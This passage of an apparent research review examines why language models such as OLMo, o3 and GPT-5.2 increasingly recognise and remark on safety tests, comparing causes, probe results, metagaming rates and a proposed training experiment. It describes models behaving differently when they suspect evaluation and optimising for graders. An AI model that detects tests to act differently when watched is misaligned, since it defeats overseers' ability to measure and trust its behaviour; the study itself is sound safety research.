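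Retraining the model without those roughly 18,000 examples would show how much of the SFT rise comes from imitation. Removing the remarks may not prevent a rise, though, since it didn't in the anti-scheming experiment. More frequent checkpoints would also help, because the rise was already over when Bharadwaj and Kirk took their first SFT measurement. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides some from a rerun of the first 100 steps, which was done to trace these remarks.

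### Why the drop after DPO is puzzling

DPO trains a model on the difference between the preferred and the rejected answers, and the preferred answers contain five times as many remarks as the rejected ones. This counts against Bharadwaj and Kirk's suggestion that DPO lowers the rate because the preferred answers contain fewer remarks than the SFT examples (8% instead of 21%). Their explanation would be right if the model imitated the preferred answers.

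The same simplification makes the problem clearer. Let $w=0.08$ be the share of preferred answers with a remark and $l=0.016$ the share of rejected ones, and suppose that the two are independent within a pair. Only the preferred answer then has a remark in $w(1-l)\approx 7.9\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected one in $l(1-w)\approx 1.5\%$. If the model makes remarks at a rate $p_0$ before DPO, the DPO loss is smallest at a rate $p$ given by

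$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{w}{1-w}-\log\frac{l}{1-l}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting that limits how far the model moves. The bracket is positive whenever $w$ is larger than $l$, so DPO should raise the rate. The 21% from the SFT data doesn't appear in the formula, except through its effect on $p_0$.

Real DPO acts on whole answers, and the two Qwen models differ in far more than their remarks about tests. Ettinger and colleagues paired a strong model with a very weak one to teach OLMo better reasoning. Training OLMo towards Qwen3 32B's way of reasoning could weaken habits it had copied from DeepSeek-R1, including its talk of tests. Safety prompts make up only about 6% of the 200,000 pairs, and the other 94% could have changed how the model reasons in general. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

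The 32B model talked about tests much less during DPO, even as it became better at mathematics and coding. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 66.2 to 70.7, and its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 75.8 to 81.9. This is evidence against the simplest version of the general-capability explanation. Capability may still affect what a model can notice, but here it didn't determine how often the model mentioned tests.

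### What the model represents

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, measures both how often models remark on being tested and how well they internally distinguish tests from real use. Counting remarks alone doesn't reveal whether that internal distinction has changed. The paper covers six open models and follows OLMo 3 through its training stages.

They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer of the model, they averaged the differences in internal activations between the two versions to get a direction that runs from "evaluator" to "real user". They then tested whether the direction could separate 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, from 100 real ChatGPT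 conversations.

AUROC, the usual score for a probe, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. In all six models, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The OLMo base models could already distinguish test prompts from real ones. SFT clearly strengthened this ability, and DPO and RLVR added little.

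The direction hardly changed after SFT. Heidari and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity among the SFT, DPO and Think models was at least 0.998. The similarity between the base model and these later models was only 0.83 for the 32B model and 0.72 for the 7B model.

This is evidence that RLVR did not teach OLMo a new concept of a test. It agrees with the o3 run, in which the model's ability to sort transcripts didn't improve significantly either. But the probe comes from prompts that openly name an evaluator. A model could keep the same concept and still get better at inferring from small clues when it applies. The stable AUROC makes that less likely, though MASK prompts differ from ordinary chats in topic, style and length, so the probe may separate them without subtle clues.

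### What the model says

To count the remarks, Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Many of these prompts give the model a role, such as a company spokesperson, and a reason to lie. One judge scored the answers on a strict scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A second judge scored the same answers from 0 to 100, with almost no guidance. The table shows the share of answers that scored above zero.

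| Stage | 32B, strict judge | 7B, strict judge | 32B, loose judge | 7B, loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9% | 0.5% | 14.9% | 9.2% |
| SFT | 3.4% | 3.7% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 3.8% | 2.5% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Think (after RLVR) | 6.1% | 3.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% |

The loose judge mostly counted remarks about things other than testing. Heidari and colleagues read 80 answers that the loose judge scored high and the strict judge scored zero, and found explicit talk of evaluation in only four. The rest typically reasoned about the assigned role or the instructions. The strict figures therefore measure remarks about testing better, and the contrast shows how much a rate can depend on the wording of the judge's instructions.

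Even the strict figures should be read with caution, because nearly all the positive scores were 1, which means "weak or ambiguous". A score of 2 means explicit awareness, and 3 means the model changed its answer because of it. For the 32B model, only about 4 of the 3,000 answers after RLVR scored 2 or 3, compared with about 16 for the base model. The rise from 0.9% to 6.1% therefore comes entirely from weak or ambiguous remarks.

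A typical remark comes from a scenario in which a recruiter asks a second time whether a candidate rigged an exam. The 32B model writes, "The user might be testing consistency here." This suspicion about the user would be reasonable in a real conversation, since real users test chatbots. Remarks on jailbreak prompts raise the same difficulty, because someone attempting a jailbreak is probing the model whether or not a researcher wrote the prompt. The OLMo counts include these weaker suspicions but the o3 count doesn't, so the percentages for the two models don't measure the same thing.

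This probably also helps to explain why the probe predicts the remarks so poorly. Within the MASK prompts, the rank correlation between how test-like the probe rates a prompt and whether the answer contains a remark never exceeded 0.15 in absolute value at any layer of the OLMo checkpoints. Only 6.1% of answers contain a remark, so even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{3\times 0.061\times 0.939}\approx 0.41$. But a random direction usually did about as well as the probe, so there is little sign of a link.

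The probe measures a contrast between an evaluator and a real user, while the remarks are mostly about a user who may be checking something. MASK prompts are also all test prompts, so the probe has to rank them against each other, which is harder than separating them from chats.

Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side made the models talk more about testing. At the strongest setting, this raised the average strict score by about 0.7 for the 7B Think model and 0.2 for the 32B one. The direction can therefore influence these remarks without being their usual trigger.

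### Where the studies disagree about DPO

Both studies found that remarks increase with SFT and again with RLVR, but their results differ for DPO, the stage in between. Bharadwaj and Kirk saw a sharp drop in the 32B model, whereas Heidari and colleagues saw a change from 3.4% to 3.8%, too small to distinguish from no change.

The most likely reason is the difference in prompts. The safety examples in OLMo's SFT and DPO data are largely harmful requests and jailbreaks, and Bharadwaj and Kirk tested on similar prompts. If OLMo learned from the SFT data to remark on being tested when it saw such requests, and DPO then weakened that habit, the drop should appear on their prompts. A MASK prompt that asks a spokesperson to deny a scandal is much less like this data, so SFT would have taught the model to make fewer such remarks there, and DPO would have had less to remove.

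The difference between the judges may also contribute. Bharadwaj and Kirk's judge flagged any explicit consideration of being evaluated, while the strict judge was meant to exclude ordinary caution. If DPO mainly removed the kind of stock phrases OLMo had copied, the strict judge could have missed much of the change.

Heidari and colleagues also cut off answers after 1,024 tokens. OLMo's reasoning can be much longer, averaging over 10,000 tokens on the reinforcement-learning tasks, so later remarks would be lost. However, the limit makes longer reasoning an unlikely explanation for a rise in test recognition within the first 1,024 tokens.

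Model size matters too. In the 7B model, the strict rate fell after DPO, from 3.7% to 2.5%. When Heidari and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt with twice the token limit and no randomness, it barely fell (4.2% to 4.1%). The increase after RLVR, from DPO to Think, appeared in both sizes under both settings, so the effect of RLVR is the more reliable finding. The effect of DPO seems to depend on which prompts researchers use.

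### What OLMo practised during RLVR

The training-environment explanation is about artificial tasks like the parcel company's repository, but OLMo's tasks are simpler. Ettinger and colleagues list about 105,000 prompts in four groups, each with its own grader.

| Kind of task | Prompts | How the grader works |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | A program compares the answer with a reference answer |
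| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Functions check up to five constraints in the prompt |
| Coding | 23,110 | A program runs test cases on the code |
| General chat | 21,387 | Another language model scores the answer, with or without a reference |

None of these tasks involves an invented company, an inbox or a chance to misbehave, and no group of them is about safety. OLMo therefore can't have learned the giveaways of alignment tests from its RLVR prompts, and the honeypot explanation that Pan and Greenblatt proposed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't apply to this stage. The tasks also give only weak support to the idea of a shifted prior. About 7,000 of the chat prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot, so training on these tasks wouldn't teach a model that graded prompts always look artificial.

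Reward for guessing what the grader wants could still play a part, mainly in the coding and chat tasks. In the tasks with precise instructions, the prompt states the constraints that the grader checks, so the model has little to guess, though it must keep checking whether its answer meets each one. The 7B Think model seems to extend this habit to a MASK scenario in which a reporter asks for confirmation of a denial. It writes that the user "might be testing if I'll comply with the no-extra-text rule". A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests how practice in checking constraints could lead a model to talk about being tested.

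The extra RLVR also changed how OLMo handles harmful requests. Its average score on Ai2's safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 in version 3 to 83.6 in version 3.1, although the added training contained no safety category. A model that reasons more about whether to refuse may more often consider why the user is making the request, including the possibility that it is a test. The remarks about testing would then be a by-product of refusing more, much as Anthropic suggested for Mythos Preview. The remarks could also lead the model to refuse more, since it refuses more often in answers that contain them. In either case, the cause would be a broader change in how the model reasons about requests.

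### New learning or the return of an old habit?

If DPO suppressed a habit that SFT had taught, RLVR may only have let it come back. OLMo would then have learned to talk about tests from DeepSeek-R1's example answers, not from the graded tasks. This is plausible because Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty that many developers use to keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, which here was the DPO model.

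Other measurements on the 32B model show the stages' broader effects. The methodology score in the table, from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), measures how well the model distinguishes coherent descriptions of an analysis from incoherent ones. The rest are benchmark results from Ettinger and colleagues. IFEval tests instruction following, and AlpacaEval compares chat answers with those of another model.

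| Measure | SFT | DPO | OLMo 3 | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Methodology score | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

AlpacaEval scores rose with DPO and then fell back to exactly their SFT level, which is consistent with long RLVR undoing part of DPO's effect. IFEval and the methodology score fell after DPO and then rose well above their SFT levels, so RLVR can also add something new to a trait that DPO had lowered. Talk about tests is therefore not the only measure that can fall and then rise, and this pattern doesn't show whether RLVR undid part of DPO's effect or added something new.

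Comparing the rate of these remarks after RLVR with the rate after SFT gives better evidence of RLVR's own effect. In the 7B model, with three answers per prompt, the strict rate was 3.7% after SFT and 3.2% after RLVR, which is consistent with a return to earlier behaviour. In the 32B model, it was 3.4% and 3.8% at the two earlier stages and 6.1% after RLVR. Because there was no dip to recover from, the 32B result favours an effect of RLVR itself, at least on MASK prompts. The probe's direction stayed the same, so the change was probably in how readily the model voiced a suspicion rather than in its understanding of what a test is.

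We can't tell whether reward directly favoured remarks about being tested, because Ai2 has not released OLMo's attempts at the RLVR tasks. Such remarks seem unlikely to help with a competition problem whose answer a program checks. If they were no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, their rise would have to come from something else that reward strengthened, such as checking requirements more carefully.

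Because OLMo is open, researchers could also test the versions that Ettinger and colleagues made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, without SFT or DPO. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. None of them went through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so if they mentioned tests more often than the base model does, that would be good evidence that training on graded tasks can produce the habit. Comparing the versions could show which kind of task produces it. The reasoning traces in the base model's training could also cause such remarks, but researchers can measure the base model's rate first and subtract it.

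A second pair of models could show whether the effect of longer RLVR depends on size. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continues the 7B model's RLVR for 1,850 steps with the same recipe. If its remarks about tests level off near the SFT rate, the better explanation for the small model would be that it is returning to an earlier habit. If they keep rising past that rate, as they did in the 32B model, even plain exercises in mathematics, code and instruction following would appear to be enough to make a model talk about tests more.

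## Could general capability or other causes explain the rise?

OLMo's extra reinforcement learning made it talk about tests more, but it also made it better at mathematics and at following instructions. The general-capability explanation attributes the increased talk of tests to these improvements. Recognising a test is an inference from evidence, like finding a bug. A model that can see that a function converts time zones in the wrong order can also see that an inbox holds only five emails, all relevant to whether to delete an audit log. Both use the same skill, so the model doesn't have to be rewarded for noticing the inbox.

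This view accounts for several facts that training environments do not easily explain. Models from several developers remark on tests, although their training differs. Anthropic removed the honeypots from Claude Opus 4.5's training, but the remarks came back. The behaviour also appeared early. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recall in *EvalDetectBench* that Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted the prompt as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention.

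### What older models could already do

The best-known evidence of an early ability to recognise tests is a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. The transcripts were split equally among chat tests, real chats, agentic tests and real agentic work. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. On chats alone, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for human reviewers. On agentic transcripts, Gemini reached 0.95 and the humans 0.996.

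GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close behind Gemini. Both date from 2024, before developers trained reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, so their results matter more for explaining the rise. Both had some reinforcement learning, at least on human preferences, and neither developer has published a list of its training tasks. But the results make it hard to argue that a model needs a vast number of synthetic environments to learn to recognise tests.

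These models were answering a direct question, so the study measured their ability to recognise tests, not their tendency to mention them. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They also cite an Apollo Research finding that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time. Those models have little space to mention anything, so the low rate doesn't show how often the thought of a test influences them.

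Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's, and from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 among Anthropic's. This pattern fits the general-capability explanation, but it also fits the training-environment explanation if the newer models also had more reinforcement learning.

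Some of these differences may come from the method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, as in the earlier study, can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they chose questions separately for each model. They also found that every judge rated real-use transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The family trends don't correct for this effect.

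### Does recognition grow with size?

A second line of evidence relates recognition to the number of parameters in a model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report on 15 open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, they built a probe from 203 example prompts and tested whether it could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in another dataset. They took the best layer and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

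$$|\text{AUROC}-0.5|\approx c\,N^{k}.$$

The distance can't exceed 0.5, so a curve of this kind has to flatten at some model size, which limits its use for forecasting. The choice of models is a larger problem. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen family, whose results didn't rise with size, and gave suspected contamination with benchmark data as a reason. Outside that family, the paper lists only ten models.

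Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applied the same kind of probe to 11 open models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family, which Chaudhary and colleagues had left out. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models to classify the prompts, their accuracy fell from 77% to 51% over the same range. The strongest probe signal among the 11 models came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

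Manek also checked the contamination argument. Given the first 60% of a test question, none of the models could reproduce much of the rest, and the questions were less predictable to all of them than similar ones from the same benchmark. Simple memorisation therefore seems a poor reason for excluding Qwen. Apart from Qwen 2.5, though, Manek tested different model generations from those Chaudhary and colleagues used, so the power law could still hold for the families they based it on, even though it doesn't hold for open models in general.

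*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, had 37 open models sort 500 of the chat transcripts from Needham's study. Model size had a modest effect, with a tenfold increase raising the AUROC by about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Going by the size trend, that is as much as making the model 5 to 270 times larger.

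Nayan and colleagues conclude that training matters more than scale. But sorting transcripts requires a model to understand the question and answer it in the right form, and base models are bad at both. OLMo's base models already distinguished test prompts from real ones internally, so instruction tuning may have helped models report that distinction.

They also found that letting a Qwen3 model reason before answering made no reliable difference, with changes below 0.015. Because this compared two modes of the same model, it shows that extra reasoning didn't help with sorting, but not what the training did. The result is therefore not evidence against reinforcement learning as a cause, even though reasoning models get so much of it.

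Different measures of test recognition also disagree. Across their models, Nayan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones and how well a probe of its internal activations separates the two kinds of prompt. A curve of probe scores against model size is therefore weak evidence of how well models would recognise tests when asked, and even weaker evidence of how often they would mention a test unprompted.

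### Neo Research's comparison of four models

In 2026, Neo Research, an AI safety lab in Singapore, ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test on Chinese models and one of Anthropic's own. The test uses a fictional scenario that threatens the model's goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI scored 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 from Zhipu 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, compared with nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

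Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score of 17% to weaker reasoning. The Next Web generalises this, writing that more capable models have consistently shown higher rates. But it also describes the score as the share of cases in which a model both recognised the test and adjusted its response. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it recognised the scenario as fictional and designed to test it, but didn't consistently act on this. The score may therefore understate how often DeepSeek recognised the test.

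Another Neo Research estimate weakens the capability explanation. The lab judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Mythos by about three to six months in cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about five months before Mythos Preview, so by this rough measure Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro are close in capability. Yet one scored 17% and the other nearly 80%. Cybersecurity skill is an imperfect stand-in for the ability to reason about a scenario's purpose, but a gap that large suggests the models differ in something besides capability.

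The design can't isolate the cause, because the four models come from four developers and differ in their reinforcement learning, example answers and pretraining text. A model trained on answers from a test-aware model could have picked up test awareness from them. Anthropic had also published its misalignment test, so any of the models may have been trained on text about it. The results also don't measure a rise over time, because they cover only one version per developer. Tests of successive versions from a single developer would be more informative, especially if the developer disclosed what had changed in training.

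### What models read and copy

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI tests, including benchmark questions, system cards, news stories about blackmail scenarios and research papers on evaluation awareness. In Needham's study, the strongest models sometimes named the source of a transcript, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench. A model can't infer such a name from odd data alone, so it must have encountered the name before, as o3 must have with "Redwood".

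*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists possible remedies, including limiting a model's exposure to information about evaluations during training. But the effect of this exposure is hard to measure. Manek's checks can detect whether a model has memorised particular questions but, as Manek concedes, not whether it has absorbed general discussion of how researchers test AI.

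Pretraining text could explain a rise between generations of models, because later models can be trained on more text about tests. This would be easy to mistake for an effect of capability, since models with later training data also tend to be more capable. But pretraining text can't explain a rise within a single reinforcement-learning run, because pretraining is over by then. Both o3 and OLMo mentioned tests more as reinforcement learning went on. These models probably learned what a test is during pretraining, but something else made them mention tests more.

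Imitation can pass the habit from one model to another, as it probably did from DeepSeek-R1 to OLMo, but it plays no direct part in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

Training on example answers can give a model a habit of mentioning graders or tests, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Reward only strengthens reasoning that appears in the model's attempts. If a model makes such remarks in 0.1% of its attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain one. If it has already picked up the habit from examples and makes them in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups will contain one. The same reinforcement-learning tasks could then strengthen the habit much faster. Filtering such remarks out of the example answers might therefore reduce a later rise as well as the starting level, provided that reward favours the remarks.

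### Tests that look like tests

Conventional tests may also be easy to recognise simply because they are artificial. OpenAI measured this as part of Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026. A real ChatGPT conversation is cut off after one of the user's messages, and a new model writes the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared such transcripts with real traffic and six groups of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts in all three conditions. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test, while monitors checked the written reasoning for explicit awareness of an alignment test and for metagaming.

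| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming evaluations | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking evaluations | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
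| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

GPT-5.2 judged an average of 99.72% of transcripts to be tests across the six groups of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious cues that a person would also notice, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Near-perfect recognition of such tests is therefore weak evidence of special training or exceptional skill at inference.

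Smaller models seem to depend on format even more. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) introduces a dataset that separates a prompt's format from its purpose. It includes casual prompts from an evaluation dataset and deployment prompts in the rigid format of a benchmark. When Nayan and colleagues tested their models on this dataset, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts, fell to 0.508 because it classified almost every prompt in benchmark format as a test.

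The low scores are partly due to the labels. The casual evaluation prompts are the opening lines of dialogues from an existing dataset, and such a line may contain no sign that it comes from a test. Even so, a model that calls a real user's request a test because it looks like a multiple-choice question hasn't inferred much about its situation.

The artificiality of tests can explain why models often recognise them, but it can't by itself explain why recognition rises. Researchers tracked o3 and OLMo through training by giving every checkpoint the same tests, so the rise must have come from changes in the models. Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence, because developers often change the tests as well as the models.

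### Have models become more suspicious in general?

The table also provides good evidence against a general shift towards suspicion in ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 labelled only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, even though the question it was asked raised that possibility. This rate is far lower than in the invented example of a shifted prior. Many of its mistakes were understandable, because the users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

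The evidence is much less reassuring for other kinds of use. Williams and colleagues left out API traffic, the Codex coding agent, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. These settings look most like training environments. Some involve no human, so a high prior of being tested would be easier to notice there than in chats.

When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models called them tests about half the time. In the labelled transcripts that *ShutdownMod* (2026) uses for calibration, real-use transcripts scored an average of 0.807 for looking like a test, and actual tests scored 0.966. The scores still separated the two kinds well, with an AUROC of 0.942. A model can therefore be very good at telling which of two transcripts is the test while rating both as probable tests.

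The models Needham tested also overestimated how often they were looking at a test. The Decoder reports that this bias was strongest in reasoning models, which would fit the idea that reinforcement learning shifts a model's prior. But some suspicion is reasonable, because many of the real transcripts in these studies come from public research datasets and a researcher was asking the question. The wording of a question can also raise all the scores. To find out whether training shifts the prior, researchers would have to ask checkpoints from one training run the same question about the same private coding sessions.

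Even simulated deployment may become easier to recognise. For agentic work, a second language model has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can reveal the simulation. This problem was still manageable in June 2026. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones once the simulator had the original code and records of past tool responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) cautions that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour found in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace honeypots for rare and serious misbehaviour.

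### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what they predict for equally capable models that had different reinforcement learning. The last row of the table gives the observations closest to that comparison so far.

| Explanation | Base models | Equal capability, different RL | Realistic tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Few remarks, even if the model can tell tests apart | More remarks after more RL on artificial tasks | Fewer remarks if the model relies on learned cues; less change if it has a habit of reasoning about graders | Many false alarms if the prior has shifted, otherwise few |
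| General capability | More capable base models recognise tests better | No difference | More capable models still notice | Few false alarms, and fewer as models improve |
| Pretraining text | Recognise tests that resemble published ones | No difference if the models read the same text | Little recognition of unpublished tests | Few false alarms |
| Imitation | Few remarks unless the text includes such reasoning | Depends on the example answers | Remarks wherever prompts resemble the examples | Some remarks, mainly on harmful requests |
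| Artificial tests | Recognise obvious tests | No difference | Close to the rate in real use | Few false alarms |
| **Observed** | OLMo's base models separate test prompts internally but rarely mention tests | No clean comparison; OLMo 3.1 had more RL than OLMo 3 and made more remarks, but was also more capable | GPT-5.2 called 5.12% of simulated deployment a test | GPT-5.2 called 5.38% of chats a test; other models called about half of coding sessions tests |

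Most of these observations fit several explanations. GPT-5.2's results on simulated deployment fit both the view that tests contain obvious signs of being tests and the view that training teaches models to recognise cues, because a replayed conversation contains neither those signs nor those cues. Simulated deployment is also designed to be close to real use, so it isn't a realistic honeypot, which would contain a temptation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still sometimes remarked on testing in the realistic scenario set in Anthropic's codebase, so realism doesn't entirely remove suspicion when a scenario contains a temptation.

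### Ability and inclination

Capability and reinforcement learning are hard to separate because developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable. The two usually increase together within a run, a new release typically brings more of both, and statistical methods can't easily separate their effects. Suppose training on coding tasks makes a model better at drawing inferences, which leads it to notice tests. Training would then have caused the rise, but only by increasing capability, so the general-capability explanation would still be right about how it happened. For the training-environment explanation to hold, training must also have an effect that remains when capability is held constant.

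Splitting remarks about tests into two factors makes it easier to see where such an effect might lie. If $a$ is the chance that a model recognises a test while working on it, and $m$ is the chance that it mentions the test once it has recognised it, the rate of remarks is

$$r=a\times m.$$

GPT-5.2's results suggest that $m$ varies far more than $a$. When asked, the model almost always recognised both mathematics problems and scheming evaluations as tests, but its reasoning contained metagaming in 1.46% of the mathematics transcripts and 61.87% of the scheming ones. Metagaming includes more than mentioning a test, so the formula applies only loosely, but differences in recognition can't explain a gap this large.

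The same reasoning applies to o3, whose ability to sort transcripts didn't improve significantly while its remarks became ten times as common. Even if $a$ had doubled from 0.5 to 1, $m$ would have had to rise about fivefold. This assumes that a model that recognises a test when asked also tends to recognise one unprompted. If o3 seldom thought about tests early in the run, $a$ could have been much lower than its sorting suggested, and more of the rise could have come from noticing.

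Models could therefore get most of their ability to recognise tests from general capability, and most of their inclination to think about tests from reinforcement learning. This fits Højmark and colleagues' prediction that capable models will more readily discover the strategy of tracking a grader. Alternatively, a more capable model might be better at judging when the purpose of a test matters, which would make it mention tests more often in ambiguous scenarios without any reward for doing so.

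If the two causes multiply, the rise cannot be divided uniquely between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because of capability and $m$ from 0.05 to 0.25 because of reinforcement learning. Remarks then rise by 18 percentage points, from 2% to 20%. Capability alone would have added 2 points and reinforcement learning alone 8. The other 8 appear only when both are present. A developer could prevent most of the rise by changing the training, even though much of it also required the increase in capability.

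### A training run that would separate them

Separating the two causes requires several copies of one model that reach the same capability by different routes. The starting point should be a checkpoint whose example answers contain no remarks about tests, so that the copies don't begin with a borrowed habit. Researchers could then train four versions:

- **Hidden checks:** reinforcement learning on synthetic environments whose graders sometimes check things that the instruction doesn't mention.
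- **Stated checks:** the same environments and tasks, but with every check written into the instruction.
- **Realistic tasks:** reinforcement learning on tasks from real repositories and conversations, with hidden checks as in the first version.
- **No reinforcement learning:** supervised training on correct solutions, without any reasoning about grading.

The comparison should use checkpoints with equal scores on a fixed set of capability measures, even if the versions took different numbers of training steps to reach those scores. If all four versions then mention tests equally often, general capability is the better explanation. If the version with hidden checks mentions tests more often than the one with stated checks, reward for guessing the grader's criteria is probably a cause. If the version with hidden checks mentions tests more often than the one with realistic tasks, the artificial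 appearance of the environments matters. If the three versions with reinforcement learning mention tests at similar rates, but more often than the fourth, reward encourages the habit even when the tasks look real or the checks are known.

Each version of the model should face the same alignment tests, capability tests and private real conversations. Researchers would need to measure both how well it distinguishes tests from real conversations and how often it remarks unprompted that it is being tested, because the training might affect only one of these. They should also repeat the experiment with a larger model. If general capability enables a model to recognise tests and reinforcement learning makes it more inclined to mention them, the difference between the versions should be greater in the larger model.

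The main obstacle is the computing needed for repeated training runs, not the number of test prompts. About 430 independent prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between remark rates of 5% and 10%. But training runs vary by chance, so each version needs several. OLMo 3.1's additional RLVR took about 113,000 GPU-hours, and three runs of each version at that scale would take about 1.35 million, not counting any repetition with a larger model. A large developer could afford this, but academic groups would probably have to use smaller models, in which the effect may be weaker.

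Matching the versions on mathematics and coding scores might also miss the capability that matters here, which is noticing that something is odd. Researchers could measure it by planting oddities that have nothing to do with testing, such as an invoice dated 31 June, and counting how often a model comments on them. If remarks about tests rise across versions but remarks about these other oddities don't, better general noticing can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could run this check on OLMo's existing checkpoints without any new training.

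## Do models that recognise a test optimise for it?

According to the training-environment explanation, models that recognise a test also optimise for whatever it appears to score. This claim needs separate evidence, because a model could recognise every test and still behave as it would with a real user.

A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better, as many people do when watched. Or it might work out what the grader rewards and do that, whether or not it is good. On most safety tests these look the same, because the grader rewards good behaviour. The behaviour differs when the model believes that the grader rewards something else.

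### Refusing harmful requests

Most research on this question counts refusals. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), the Goodfire and AISI study that compared the two OLMo versions, used about 19 benchmarks to check whether models refuse more often when their reasoning mentions a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk report that about 3–6% of answers contained such a mention, and that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in these answers than in the others.

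Remarks this rare can't change an overall score much. Even if one model had both the highest share and the largest gap, and the remarks caused the whole gap, they would raise its refusal rate by only about $0.06\times 18\approx 1.1$ points. The effect would be larger if models also refuse more when they recognise a test without saying so.

The gap could also arise without any effect of awareness, because the prompts that look most like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway. In an invented example, half of a benchmark's prompts are blatant and half are ambiguous. The model refuses 95% of the blatant prompts and 60% of the ambiguous ones, whether or not it mentions a test. But it mentions a test in 10% of its answers to blatant prompts and only 2% of its answers to ambiguous ones. The refusal rate is then 89% among answers that mention a test and 77% among the rest, a gap of 12 points,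 even though mentioning a test did not change any answer.

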